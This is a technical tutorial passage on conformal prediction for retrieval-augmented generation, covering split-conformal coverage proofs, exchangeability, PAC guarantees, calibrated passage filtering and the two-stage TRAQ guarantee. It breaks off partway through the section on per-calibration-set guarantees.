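# Conformal guarantees for retrieval-augmented generation pipelines

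## Retrieval-augmented generation and conformal prediction

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a collection of documents, called the corpus, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Developers use RAG to give a model access to specialised or recent documents and to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but invented statements. RAG does not include an estimate of how often the answers will still be wrong.

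Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can supply such a figure. It takes any predictive model, good or bad, and a few hundred examples with known answers. It returns a set of outputs instead of a single one, and the set contains a correct output at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method is older than RAG. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces its most common version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gave the first end-to-end guarantee for a RAG pipeline.

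### The two-stage pipeline

Li and colleagues use the question "Who played in the film *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland?", to which James Mason is a correct answer. The retriever, or search component, scores the passages in the corpus against the question and returns the best K, here 20, as the candidate pool. It converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes their inner product as the score. A higher score means a closer match. The generator, which is the language model, then receives the question and retrieved text and writes an answer.

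A standard pipeline that used only the top passage answered this question with Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand, but never James Mason. Hollywood has filmed *A Star Is Born* several times, and Busey and Streisand appeared in the 1976 version, so the top passage probably described the wrong film. That would be a retrieval failure, in which the gold passage, the one an annotator has marked as containing the evidence for the correct answer, never reaches the generator. Such failures can be frequent. On a set of biomedical questions, the retriever that Li and colleagues trained had the relevant passage among its top 20 for only 75.7% of the test questions.

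The generator can also fail when retrieval succeeds. For example, it may receive the cast list of the right film and still answer incorrectly with "Judy Garland". A user who sees only the answer cannot tell this from a retrieval failure. A retrieval failure does not always produce a wrong answer, because a language model can sometimes answer correctly from what it learned in training. Li and colleagues say this is why their answer sets contained a correct answer more often than the target required.

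### Split conformal prediction

The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, keeps the examples used for calibration separate from those used to train the model. Suppose a developer has 300 questions, each with a gold passage and a correct answer, and has trained neither the retriever nor the generator on them. These 300 questions are the calibration set. The procedure has four steps, for n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α:

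1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is low when an output fits the input well and high when it does not. For passages, one minus the similarity between passage and question will do, if similarity runs from 0 to 1.
2. Compute this score for the correct output of each calibration example. With passages, that means one score per question, the score of its gold passage.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
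4. For a new question, keep every output that scores at or below the threshold.

With n = 300 and α = 0.10, the product is 301 × 0.9 = 270.9, so the threshold is the 271st smallest score. If that score is 0.38, the pipeline keeps every passage that scores 0.38 or less among the 20 in the pool for the Judy Garland question. It might keep two passages for an easy question and fifteen for a vague one.

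The proof that this works needs only the ranks of the scores. Add the score of the new question's correct output, which nobody can compute yet, to the 300 calibration scores. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 301. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. A new score of rank 271 or lower has at most 270 calibration scores below it, so it does not exceed the 271st smallest of them, and the pipeline keeps the correct output. A new score of rank 272 or higher has at least 271 calibration scores below it, and the pipeline drops the correct output. Therefore

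P(the set contains the correct output) = k / (n + 1) = 271 / 301 ≈ 0.9003,

and in general k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α, because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This probability is the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give essentially this proof, and ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties it exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), a third of a percentage point here. The calculation also explains the odd-looking n + 1. The 270th score, which is the plain 90% point of the 300, would give 270/301, or 89.7%, and miss the target.

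The size of the calibration set limits how small α can be. The rank k must not exceed n, which requires α ≥ 1/(n + 1). With 300 calibration questions, the smallest usable α is 1/301, or about 0.33%. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 questions; with fewer, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every candidate.

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score, because coverage comes from the calibration. If the retriever assigned scores at random, a threshold at the 271st smallest score would still give 90% coverage, but the pipeline would keep about 18 of every 20 passages. The sets are small enough to be useful only if the score is informative.

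### Exchangeability

The proof depends on the new score being equally likely to take any rank. This follows from exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new example stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed bank of questions. Exchangeable examples must all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent.

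In a RAG pipeline, questions must be exchangeable together with everything attached to them. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume exchangeability for whole bundles, each made up of a claim, its retrieved passages and its gold evidence. The 20 passages in a pool share the same question, so 300 pools of 20 do not count as 6,000 calibration examples.

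A developer can break exchangeability without noticing. Suppose a team compares two retrievers on the 300 calibration questions, keeps the better one, and then computes the threshold from the same questions. The chosen retriever may have done better partly by luck. If so, the scores on those questions will be lower than on new ones, and the threshold will be too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar example to show how the guarantee can fail even when the original data were exchangeable. The team can avoid this problem by choosing the retriever on separate data. Li and colleagues, for example, split 1,000 questions into 300 for calibration, 300 for tuning and 400 for testing.

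The retriever can also undermine the conformal guarantee. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select passages and improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. However, they warn that the statistical guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up. A conformal threshold can therefore be a useful filter even in a pipeline where its 90% guarantee does not hold. Exchangeability also fails when users' questions or the corpus change after calibration, which a later section covers.

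### Average coverage and the PAC guarantee

The 90% is an average over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which group A makes up 90% of the people and group B 10%. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, a RAG pipeline could meet its guarantee by handling common questions perfectly, even if it failed on every question about a rare disease.

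Users would prefer 90% coverage for each individual question, but in general they cannot have it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, for every possible data distribution, would have to include any given output, however absurd, with probability at least 90%. This is because a finite sample can never rule out an unseen input with an unusual answer. Free-form questions are close to this case because they seldom repeat word for word. Coverage can be guaranteed for each of a few groups by using separate thresholds, but each group then needs its own calibration data. With ten topics and 30 calibration questions per topic, each topic's threshold for 90% coverage is the 28th smallest of its 30 scores, and there is no finite threshold for an α below 1/31.

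Coverage is also an average over calibration sets, but a team has only one set of 300 questions, which may happen to be easy. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the coverage a calibration set gives on future questions follows a Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. For 300 questions, the distribution is Beta(271, 30), with a mean of 90.03% and a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. About 47% of such calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about 12% below 88%.

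A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee deals with this by adding a confidence level. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on future questions is at least 1 − α. This requires a looser threshold. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the developer finds the largest number of calibration misses, m, for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α has at most a δ chance of being m or lower. For n = 300 and α = δ = 0.10, m is 22, so the threshold moves from the 271st to the 278th smallest score. Average coverage rises to 278/301, or 92.4%, and the share of calibration sets that fall short of 90% coverage drops from 47% to about 7%. The PAC guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores resemble the distribution they came from.

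The finite test set adds further noise to the coverage measured in an experiment. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of the number of covered test examples. When there are no ties, this distribution depends only on n, α and the size of the test set. With 300 calibration and 400 test questions, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 2.3 points, so a single run that measures 88% at a 90% target is no evidence that the method has failed.

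### Three kinds of promise

"90% reliable" can mean quite different things for a RAG pipeline. Split conformal prediction most directly guarantees coverage, meaning that the answer set contains a correct answer for at least 90% of questions on average. The user still has to work out which answer in the set is correct. For the Judy Garland question, the method of Li and colleagues returned five names, including James Mason, Lady Gaga and Danny Kaye.

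For pipelines that write paragraphs, claim filtering can provide a guarantee about the text. It splits the text into separate statements and removes those whose support score falls below a threshold, which is calibrated so that every remaining statement is supported in, say, 90% of texts. Jenkins and Cardei distinguish claims that the retrieved passages support, claims that they contradict, and ungrounded claims, which may be true but have no basis in those passages. If the generator names James Mason from its training data while every passage concerns the 1976 film, the claim is true but ungrounded. A filter can also meet the guarantee by deleting nearly every statement, so the guarantee is of little use without a count of the statements that remain.

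The remaining guarantee applies to pipelines that can abstain by returning no answer or "I do not know". It bounds the error rate among the questions they answer. If a pipeline answers 400 of 1,000 questions under a 10% bound, about 40 of those answers may be wrong. Set coverage does not provide this bound. Suppose a pipeline with 90% coverage returns a single answer for 500 of 1,000 questions and a longer set for the rest. All 100 misses could fall among the single answers, making 20% of them wrong.

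Claim filtering and abstention often rely on risk control, which bounds the average of a loss instead of the probability of a miss. The loss might be the share of needed passages missing from the retrieval set. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the bound for losses that never increase as the threshold loosens. For a loss between 0 and 1, the developer picks the strictest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration set is at most α − (1 − α)/n, and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With 300 questions and α = 0.10, the limit is 0.097. If the loss counts misses, this allows 29 of them and gives the 271st score as the threshold again. The error rate among answered questions does not meet the condition, because a stricter rule for answering can raise it. For example, if a pipeline with 8 errors in 100 answers withholds 20 correct ones, its error rate rises from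 8% to 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates handle a similar case by testing many candidate thresholds on the calibration set, correcting for the number of tests, and accepting only thresholds that pass. The result holds with a chosen confidence, as a PAC guarantee does. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition on the loss with stability, which limits how much the loss may increase when the developer chooses the threshold without the new example, and recovers the original theorem as a special case.

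## Calibrating which passages are kept

A standard RAG pipeline gives the generator a fixed number of passages, such as the top five. Five may be too few for a vague question and too many for a precise one, and the developer has no estimate of how often they include the evidence. A conformal method replaces the fixed number with a score threshold, computed from gold-passage scores as in the previous section. The retrieval set contains every passage in the candidate pool that meets the threshold, so its size varies from question to question.

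### The retrieval set in TRAQ

In TRAQ, Li and colleagues write R(q, p) for the inner product of the embeddings of question q and passage p, and use its negative as the nonconformity score. Each of the N calibration questions has one annotated gold passage, p*. The error budget for retrieval, α_ret, is the share of questions for which the retrieval set may miss that passage. The retrieval set is

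C_ret(q) = {p : −R(q, p) ≤ τ_ret},

where τ_ret is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α_ret)⌉-th smallest of the N scores −R(q, p*). With N = 300 and α_ret = 0.05, this is the 286th smallest. If that score is −70, the pipeline keeps every passage whose inner product with the question is at least 70. The ranking argument from the previous section then gives

P(p* ∈ C_ret(q)) ≥ 1 − α_ret.

This holds only if the gold passage is in the pool of 20, because no threshold can keep a passage that the retriever never returned. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met this condition, and a later section covers the others. Even so, they report large retrieval sets, typically around 15 passages, and the generator has to process each passage separately.

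A passage's rank in the pool would also work as a nonconformity score. If the calibrated threshold were rank 12, the pipeline would keep the top 12 passages for every question. The number would still be fixed, but it would come with a guarantee. With similarity scores, the number can vary by question. But the same threshold applies to all questions, so a question whose wording gives every passage a low similarity may end up with no passages.

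### One gold passage, all of them or a fraction

When each question has one gold passage, there is only one way to keep the evidence. Many questions have several. Take "Was James Mason older than Judy Garland?", with the two actors' biographies as gold passages, and suppose that Garland's has a nonconformity score of 0.1 and Mason's 0.6. With a threshold of 0.38, the pipeline keeps Garland's biography and drops Mason's. Whether this counts as a success depends on the guarantee, and each version of the guarantee uses different scores from this question in calibration:

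| What the pipeline should keep | Scores used from this question | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At least one gold passage | 0.1, the minimum | The set contains some gold passage with probability at least 1 − α |
| All gold passages | 0.6, the maximum | The set contains every gold passage with probability at least 1 − α |
| A fraction of gold passages | 0.1 and 0.6, pooled with those of other questions | The set contains a randomly drawn gold passage with probability at least 1 − α |

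Split conformal prediction can use either the minimum or the maximum score among a question's gold passages without modification, because each gives one score per question. The minimum is at or below the threshold exactly when the retained set contains at least one gold passage, and the maximum is exactly when it contains all of them. A guarantee on the fraction of gold passages kept needs a correction, because one question can have several scores.

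A guarantee that at least one gold passage is kept is enough when the gold passages are interchangeable. If two cast lists both name James Mason, either one can answer the question about *A Star Is Born*. The question about the actors' ages needs both biographies, so an at-least-one guarantee could hold for every question of this kind without the generator ever receiving enough evidence to answer.

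Keeping every supporting passage requires a larger set. Jenkins and Cardei compared the two versions on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. With a 90% target, calibrating on the minimum kept at least one supporting passage for 92.1% of claims, but kept all of them for only 45.7%. Calibrating on the maximum kept all of them for 91.6% of claims, but increased the average set from 3.26 passages to 8.31. They recommend the minimum when a reviewer needs one good passage to inspect, and the maximum for audits and citations.

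The maximum also requires more annotation, since someone has to find every gold passage. The minimum requires only the most similar passage that answers the question. *CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum in an early procedure. A person or a language model writes questions that the corpus can answer. For each question, the annotator reads passages from most to least similar, stops at the first one that contains an answer, and records its similarity for calibration. The pipeline then searches the whole corpus and retrieves every passage whose similarity is above the resulting cutoff. This avoids losing evidence to a small candidate pool, but the retrieved set may be too long for the generator's input.

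Rouzrokh and colleagues published the procedure and a software package without measuring coverage. Their cutoff is a plain percentile without the n + 1 correction. Omitting the correction lowers coverage by about a third of a percentage point with 300 questions. Calibrating on model-written questions is probably a bigger risk. A model that writes a question from a passage may reuse its wording, which would make the calibration similarities higher than those of real users' questions and the cutoff too strict.

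### Why pooled passages are not separate examples

The simplest way to aim for a given fraction of gold passages is to pool their scores across all questions and take the usual threshold, but the usual proof does not cover this. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, illustrate the problem using pupils sampled from classrooms. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a shuffle that ignores the classes changes the joint distribution. Gold passages behave similarly, because an oddly worded question can lower the similarity scores of all its passages at once.

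Pooling scores from passages that share a question can push coverage below the target. Suppose 30 calibration questions have ten gold passages each, and all ten passages for a question have the same score. For 99% coverage, the threshold is the score at rank 298 of the pooled 300, which is the largest of the 30 distinct values. A new question's score exceeds that value with probability 1/31, so the true coverage is 96.8%. The 300 scores contain only as much information as 30 questions, which is too few for a 99% target.

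Pooling also gives more weight to questions with more gold passages. Suppose 100 questions have ten gold passages each and 200 have one, for a total of 1,200. Suppose also that the 1,000 passages in the first group all have lower nonconformity scores than the 200 in the second. The pooled 90% threshold then drops 119 passages, all from the second group. About 40% of the questions lose their only gold passage, even though the pipeline keeps 90% of the gold passages.

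Lee and colleagues correct for both problems by weighting. With n questions, each gold passage gets the weight 1/((n + 1)m), where m is the number of gold passages for its question, and the remaining weight of 1/(n + 1) goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − α, the pipeline then keeps a gold passage drawn at random from those for a new question. In the example with 1,200 passages, the weighted threshold drops 29 single passages instead of 119. With the 30 questions, the finite scores have a total weight of 30/31, which is below 0.99, so the threshold for 99% coverage is correctly infinite.

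Another solution is to calibrate on one gold passage drawn at random for each question. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) recommends repeating the draw when a coverage guarantee matters.

A third method is risk control, where the loss is the fraction of a question's gold passages missing from the retrieval set. For question i, with gold passages G_i and retrieval set C_i, the loss is 1 − |C_i ∩ G_i| / |G_i|. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses the same loss for finding the relevant pixels in an image. For 300 questions and α = 0.10, the limit of 0.097 on the average loss, given earlier, allows a total loss of up to 29.1. The question about the actors' ages adds 0.5 to this total if the pipeline drops one biography. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*,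 use the same rule for search results and treat a query with all its documents as one example. The rule selects the same threshold as the weighting of Lee and colleagues, since both require the kept fractions to add up to at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In *Conformal Risk Control*, this kind of calibration, with 4,000 calibration images, kept the average share of missed objects in photographs at 9.96% for a limit of 10%.

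### Filtering the context before generation

Published filters for RAG have nevertheless used plain pooling. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for pipelines that retrieve several times, and *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to shorten the generator's input. Chakraborty's team cut the retrieved documents into overlapping snippets of 500 characters. One version of their filter scored each snippet by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's, and another used a relevance rating from GPT-4o. Llama 3.3-70B labelled the snippets as relevant or irrelevant, and the team reviewed a tenth of them by hand, so the guarantee applies to relevance as labelled by Llama.

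They tested the filters on two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, with separate topics for calibration and testing. On both, the filters kept the target share of relevant snippets or slightly more for every α from 0.05 to 0.40. For NeuCLIR they also measured answer quality with ARGUE F1, which compares the generated answers with facts listed by human annotators. Without a filter, the score was 0.69.

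| Target coverage | Embedding filter: context removed | Embedding filter: F1 | GPT-4o filter: context removed | GPT-4o filter: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

The gains at the 95% and 90% targets passed a significance test, but they are small. The GPT-4o filter's ratings take only a few distinct values, so it removed almost the same share of the context at the 90% and 80% targets, yet F1 differed by 0.02 between them. A rise in F1 from 0.69 to 0.70 is therefore weak evidence of better answers. There is stronger evidence that the pipeline could lose a third to a half of its context with little harm.

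Chakraborty and colleagues also tried uncalibrated filters. Keeping the top 30 snippets removed 30% of the context but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. A cosine cutoff of 0.50 removed 35% of the context and kept an average of 76% of the relevant snippets per query. This second result is puzzling because the calibrated embedding filter, which also uses one cosine cutoff for all queries, removed the same 35% with a coverage target of 90%. With the same embeddings, two such cutoffs should keep nearly the same snippets. One possible reason for the difference is the averaging, since pooled coverage gives more weight to queries with many relevant snippets.

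Geissler and colleagues found that filtering had much larger effects, in both directions. They used BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, with ten passages per question and a 90% target. Their 13 datasets were the 12 parts of RAGBench and Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries. A passage counted as correct if it came from the document that held the reference answer, and for Natural Questions its wording also had to overlap enough with that answer. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they were consistent. Filtering raised the share of consistent answers on nine datasets and lowered it on four, though several of the gains were within the margin of error. The largest gain was on ExpertQA, from 53.0% to 59.5%. On the financial questions of TAT-QA, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7%.

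Geissler and colleagues suggest using the share of questions for which the filter keeps at least one passage as a warning sign. This share was 91.1% on Natural Questions but only 61.4% on TAT-QA, where the filter almost always kept either all ten passages or none, leaving the generator with no passages for about 39% of questions. This can happen when scores vary more between questions than between the passages for one question, because a single threshold then accepts or rejects all of a question's passages together.

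The 91.1% on Natural Questions includes questions for which the filter kept only wrong passages, so it is not a coverage rate. Calibration on correct passages bounds the probability that a correct passage lands above the threshold, but Geissler and colleagues describe the guarantee as the probability that a passage above the threshold is correct. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If 1,000 of 10,000 passages are correct, and the filter keeps 900 of them along with 6,000 wrong ones, it has 90% coverage, but only 13% of the passages it keeps are correct.

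### Separate sets for supporting and refuting passages

A passage can also be relevant because it contradicts a claim. A filter calibrated only on supporting passages may drop it, leaving the user unaware that the sources disagree. Jenkins and Cardei's method, Conformal Evidence Sets, therefore builds a support set and a refutation set for each claim. A language model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another gives each passage a support probability p⁺ and a contradiction probability p⁻. The nonconformity scores are 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The method sets the support threshold using the minimum score for each calibration claim that has at least one gold supporting passage, and sets the refutation threshold the same way using claims with refuting passages.

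One claim in VitaminC is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. The Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases in one revision and 40,627 in another. With α = 0.10, the method puts the 40,625 revision in the support set and the 40,627 revision in the refutation set.

Jenkins and Cardei calibrated on 2,000 VitaminC claims and tested on 2,000 others. Each pool consisted of the claim's labelled passages and six random passages from other claims, so the experiment tested the calibration without a retriever. Coverage here is the share of claims for which a set contained at least one gold passage of its kind:

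| Target | Support coverage | Refutation coverage | Average support set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 4.87 passages |
| 90% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 3.26 passages |
| 80% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 2.03 passages |

Each target applies to one set at a time, and the chance that both succeed is lower, as the section on error budgets explains. Rounding up the rank adds at most 0.05 points with 2,000 claims, too little to explain the excess over the targets. Jenkins and Cardei suspect that many probabilities cluster near their extremes, where a threshold cannot separate them. An uncalibrated rule that kept passages with a probability of at least 0.7 reached only 75.2% coverage for support and 54.2% for refutation. A fixed cutoff of 0.10 did about as well as the calibrated threshold, with 3.07 passages at roughly 91% support coverage, but finding it required the test labels, which calibration does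 not need.

### Why calibrated evidence does not give a calibrated verdict

A user who checks a claim usually wants to know whether it is true. Jenkins and Cardei derive a verdict from the two sets. If only one set contains passages, it decides the verdict. If both do, the set with the higher top probability decides, and if both are empty, the program abstains. Suppose that in the coronavirus example the 40,625 revision has a support probability of 0.97 and the 40,627 revision has a contradiction probability of 0.98. The verdict is then "refuted" by a margin of 0.01. But both probabilities measure how clearly a revision supports or contradicts the claim, not whether its count is correct. Coverage is perfect even if the verdict is wrong, because both sets contain the right evidence.

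The coverage guarantee also limits only how often evidence is left out, so the sets can still include other passages. On VitaminC, the calibrated support threshold was 0.918, so a passage needed a support probability of only 0.082 to enter the support set. On average, fewer than half of the passages in that set were gold supporting passages. The refutation guarantee applies only to claims that have refuting evidence in the pool. For other claims, the calibration does not bound the chance that an irrelevant passage enters the refutation set and changes the verdict.

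When Jenkins and Cardei switched to a weaker scoring model and recalibrated, support coverage fell only to 87.7%, against a 90% target, but verdict accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 51.6%. Coverage held up because the average support set grew from 3.26 to 6.71 passages. VitaminC is a poor test of absolute verdict accuracy, since 803 of the 804 claims with a single correct verdict were supported and always answering "supported" would have scored 99.9%. The drop still shows that recalibration did not restore verdict accuracy. When the researchers required a larger margin between the two sides, the weaker model's accuracy on the claims it still decided fell to 36.3%.

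## Combining passages and answers into one guarantee

The generator can give a wrong answer even when the retrieval set contains the gold passage. TRAQ (Li et al., NAACL 2024) therefore calibrates a second threshold, for answers, and combines the two stages so that the final set contains a correct answer at the rate the developer chose.

### An answer set for one passage

Conformal prediction needs a score for every candidate output. With free text there is no fixed list of candidates, and a generator can word the same answer in many ways. In an example from Li and colleagues, one response calls deep learning a subset of machine learning, while another calls machine learning a superset of deep learning. A generator that assigns a high probability to this fact would still split that probability between the two wordings, so each would look less certain than it should. Some commercial models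 also don't provide these probabilities.

TRAQ measures confidence in an answer by how often the generator repeats it. The generator receives the question with one passage and writes 30 responses, sampled at random so that they can differ. A program then groups responses with the same meaning into clusters, and an answer's confidence is its cluster's share of the 30 responses. If 21 responses name James Mason, that answer has a confidence of 0.7. The nonconformity score is the negative of this share.

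Li and colleagues tried two ways to test whether responses mean the same thing. The first groups two responses if their Rouge score, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. The second groups them if a language model judges that each implies the other.

Rouge takes little compute but is crude. Its simplest form, Rouge-1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. "James Mason" and "actor James Mason" score 4/5, or 0.8, so Rouge-1 groups them together. "Sid Luft" and "Sidney Luft" score only 0.5 and are kept separate, even though both name the producer of the 1954 film. Rouge-1 would also merge the contradictory answers "The Great Lakes meet the ocean" and "The Great Lakes do not meet the ocean", which score 0.86.

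To calibrate the answer threshold, the developer gives the generator each calibration question together with its gold passage, regardless of where the retriever ranked that passage. The generator writes its 30 responses, and the developer records the score of the correct cluster. With an error budget of α_ans for this stage, the threshold τ_ans is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α_ans)⌉-th smallest of the N scores. The answer set for question q and passage p is then

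C_ans(q, p) = {r : −(share of the 30 responses in r's cluster) ≤ τ_ans}.

For the gold passage p*, the ranking argument gives

P(C_ans(q, p*) contains a correct answer) ≥ 1 − α_ans.

The argument still holds with random sampling, as long as the generator produces responses in the same way for calibration questions and new ones. It also requires at least one of the 30 responses written from the gold passage to be correct, since no threshold can keep an answer that the generator never wrote. A later section covers questions that fail this condition.

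Suppose the developer allows an error of 0.05 for each stage, for a total of 0.10. With 300 calibration questions, each stage's threshold is its 286th smallest score. For passages, this was −70 in the previous section's example. For answers, suppose it is −0.10, so the pipeline keeps every answer that appears in at least 3 of the 30 responses.

Answer scores can take only 30 different values, so ties are common. If the correct cluster has four or more responses for 280 of the calibration questions and exactly three for another 12, the threshold is set at three responses and includes all 12. It then covers 292 calibration questions instead of the 286 required, so coverage is still valid but higher than the target.

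### From passages to a final set

For a new question, the pipeline does not know which of the kept passages is the gold one. It therefore builds an answer set for every passage in the retrieval set, always with the same threshold, and takes their union. This aggregated set is

C_agg(q) = ⋃ C_ans(q, p), over all p in C_ret(q).

The example below uses the question about who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. The scores and counts are invented, and a real retrieval set would usually be longer.

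| Passage | Inner product | Responses out of 30 | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1976 film | 79 | Gary Busey 16, Judy Garland 12, Barbra Streisand 2 | Gary Busey, Judy Garland |
| Cast of the 1954 film (gold) | 76 | James Mason 21, Judy Garland 8, Jack Carson 1 | James Mason, Judy Garland |
| The 2018 film | 73 | Lady Gaga 15, Bradley Cooper 13, Sam Elliott 2 | Lady Gaga, Bradley Cooper |
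| Judy Garland's life | 71 | James Mason 14, Sidney Luft 11, Danny Kaye 5 | James Mason, Sidney Luft, Danny Kaye |
| The 1937 film | 66 | none, because the passage misses the threshold of 70 | none |

Li and colleagues' pipeline, dividing the error budget equally, returned seven names for this question after removing duplicates: Gary Busey, Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Bradley Cooper, Sidney Luft and Danny Kaye. The five names mentioned earlier came from a version that tuned the division, which a later section explains.

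The wrong answers in the table come from different errors. "Lady Gaga" is correct for the 2018 version of *A Star Is Born*, but the question is about another version, so the error was retrieving an irrelevant passage. "Judy Garland" comes partly from the gold passage, and there the generator's error was giving an answer that didn't fit the question. The retrieval threshold could have removed "Lady Gaga" by excluding the passage on the 2018 film, but it could not have removed "Judy Garland" without also excluding the gold passage.

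### Why the guarantee holds

The proof defines two failures for a new question:

- **A:** the retrieval set does not contain the gold passage.
- **B:** the answer set for the gold passage does not contain a correct answer.

Failure B depends on what the generator would produce from the gold passage, so it is defined even for questions where the retrieval set lacks that passage. The developer can therefore calibrate the generator separately by giving it the gold passage.

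If neither failure occurs, the gold passage is in the retrieval set, and its answer set contains a correct answer. The aggregated set includes that whole answer set, so it contains the correct answer too. It can therefore miss only if A or B occurs, and the union bound gives

P(C_agg(q) contains no correct answer) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) ≤ α_ret + α_ans.

Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α, where α = α_ret + α_ans. In the running example, each failure has probability at most 15/301, so the final set contains a correct answer with probability at least 271/301, or 90.03%.

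The two failures do not have to be independent. The exact formula is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and leaving out the last term can only raise the total. This matters because a badly worded question may well confuse both the retriever and the generator. The developer can also compute both thresholds from the same 300 questions, even though the thresholds then depend on each other.

The cost of ignoring the overlap depends on how often the failures coincide. If each occurs for exactly 5% of questions, the chance of at least one is:

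| Relation between the failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 10% |
| They are independent | 9.75% |
| They always coincide | 5% |

Assuming independence would tighten the bound by only a quarter of a percentage point. The bound is overly conservative only when both stages fail mostly on the same questions.

Jenkins and Cardei measured the waste for a different pair, their support and refutation sets. On the 1,196 test claims with gold evidence on both sides, a budget of 0.05 per set guarantees that both succeed at least 90% of the time, and the measured rate was 92.1%. With 0.10 per set, the guarantee was 80% and the measured rate was 84.3%. Much of this difference arose because each set exceeded its own target, so a better way of combining them could have recovered little. A retriever and a generator could overlap more or less than these two sets did.

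Calibrating each stage at 90% is not enough for a pipeline that should be right 90% of the time. With two such stages, the union bound guarantees only 80%, and independent failures would give 81%. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calculates that three independent stages at 90% all succeed only 72.9% of the time. The developer can guarantee 90% across K stages by giving each an error budget of 0.10/K, which follows from the union bound.

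*TRAC* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023), the first version of this work, treated each stage as a statistical test and tried combining the tests through the harmonic mean of their p-values as well as through the union bound. Both methods allow the tests to be dependent, but the harmonic mean's guarantee holds only approximately for a finite calibration set. The harmonic mean also produced slightly larger answer sets in the paper's experiment, and the later version uses only the union bound.

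### Only the gold passage counts in the proof

The proof counts a success only when the pipeline keeps the gold passage and the generator answers correctly from it. In the table, the correct answer, James Mason, also appears in the answer set for the passage on Garland's life, so the final set would have contained it even if the pipeline had dropped the gold passage. The proof would count that as a failure, so such cases can only raise coverage above the guaranteed level.

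The proof also puts no limit on wrong answers from other passages. The threshold of 3 responses in 30 was calibrated on gold passages, not on articles about the wrong film. A generator can be very confident when it reads such an article, as the 15 responses for Lady Gaga show, so a large share of the responses does not guarantee that an answer is correct. These wrong answers enlarge the final set, as the next section explains.

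Placing all the kept passages in one prompt, as standard RAG pipelines do, would shorten the procedure but break the proof. The calibration measures how the generator answers when the prompt contains only the gold passage, and the generator may answer differently when the prompt also contains three articles about other films. The probability of Failure B would then be unknown. The developer could calibrate the generator on combined prompts instead, but the guarantee would need a different proof.

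Shortening the final set can also break the guarantee. For example, keeping only the most frequent answer would discard the correct one whenever another answer had more responses. Removing duplicates is safe if the clustering is sound, because a copy of the correct answer remains. But if the program merged the two statements about the Great Lakes and displayed only one, the correct answer could disappear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that invalid clustering may combine unrelated answers.

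### A guarantee for one calibration set

The 90% guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With 300 calibration questions, a budget of 0.05, and no ties, a stage's true coverage is below 95% for about 46% of calibration sets. Li and colleagues therefore provide a PAC version, TRAQ-P, whose guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for the developer's own calibration set.

This version has to divide two quantities between the stages: the error budget α, as before, and δ, the permitted chance of a misleading calibration set. Each stage gets a confidence level of 1 − δ/2:

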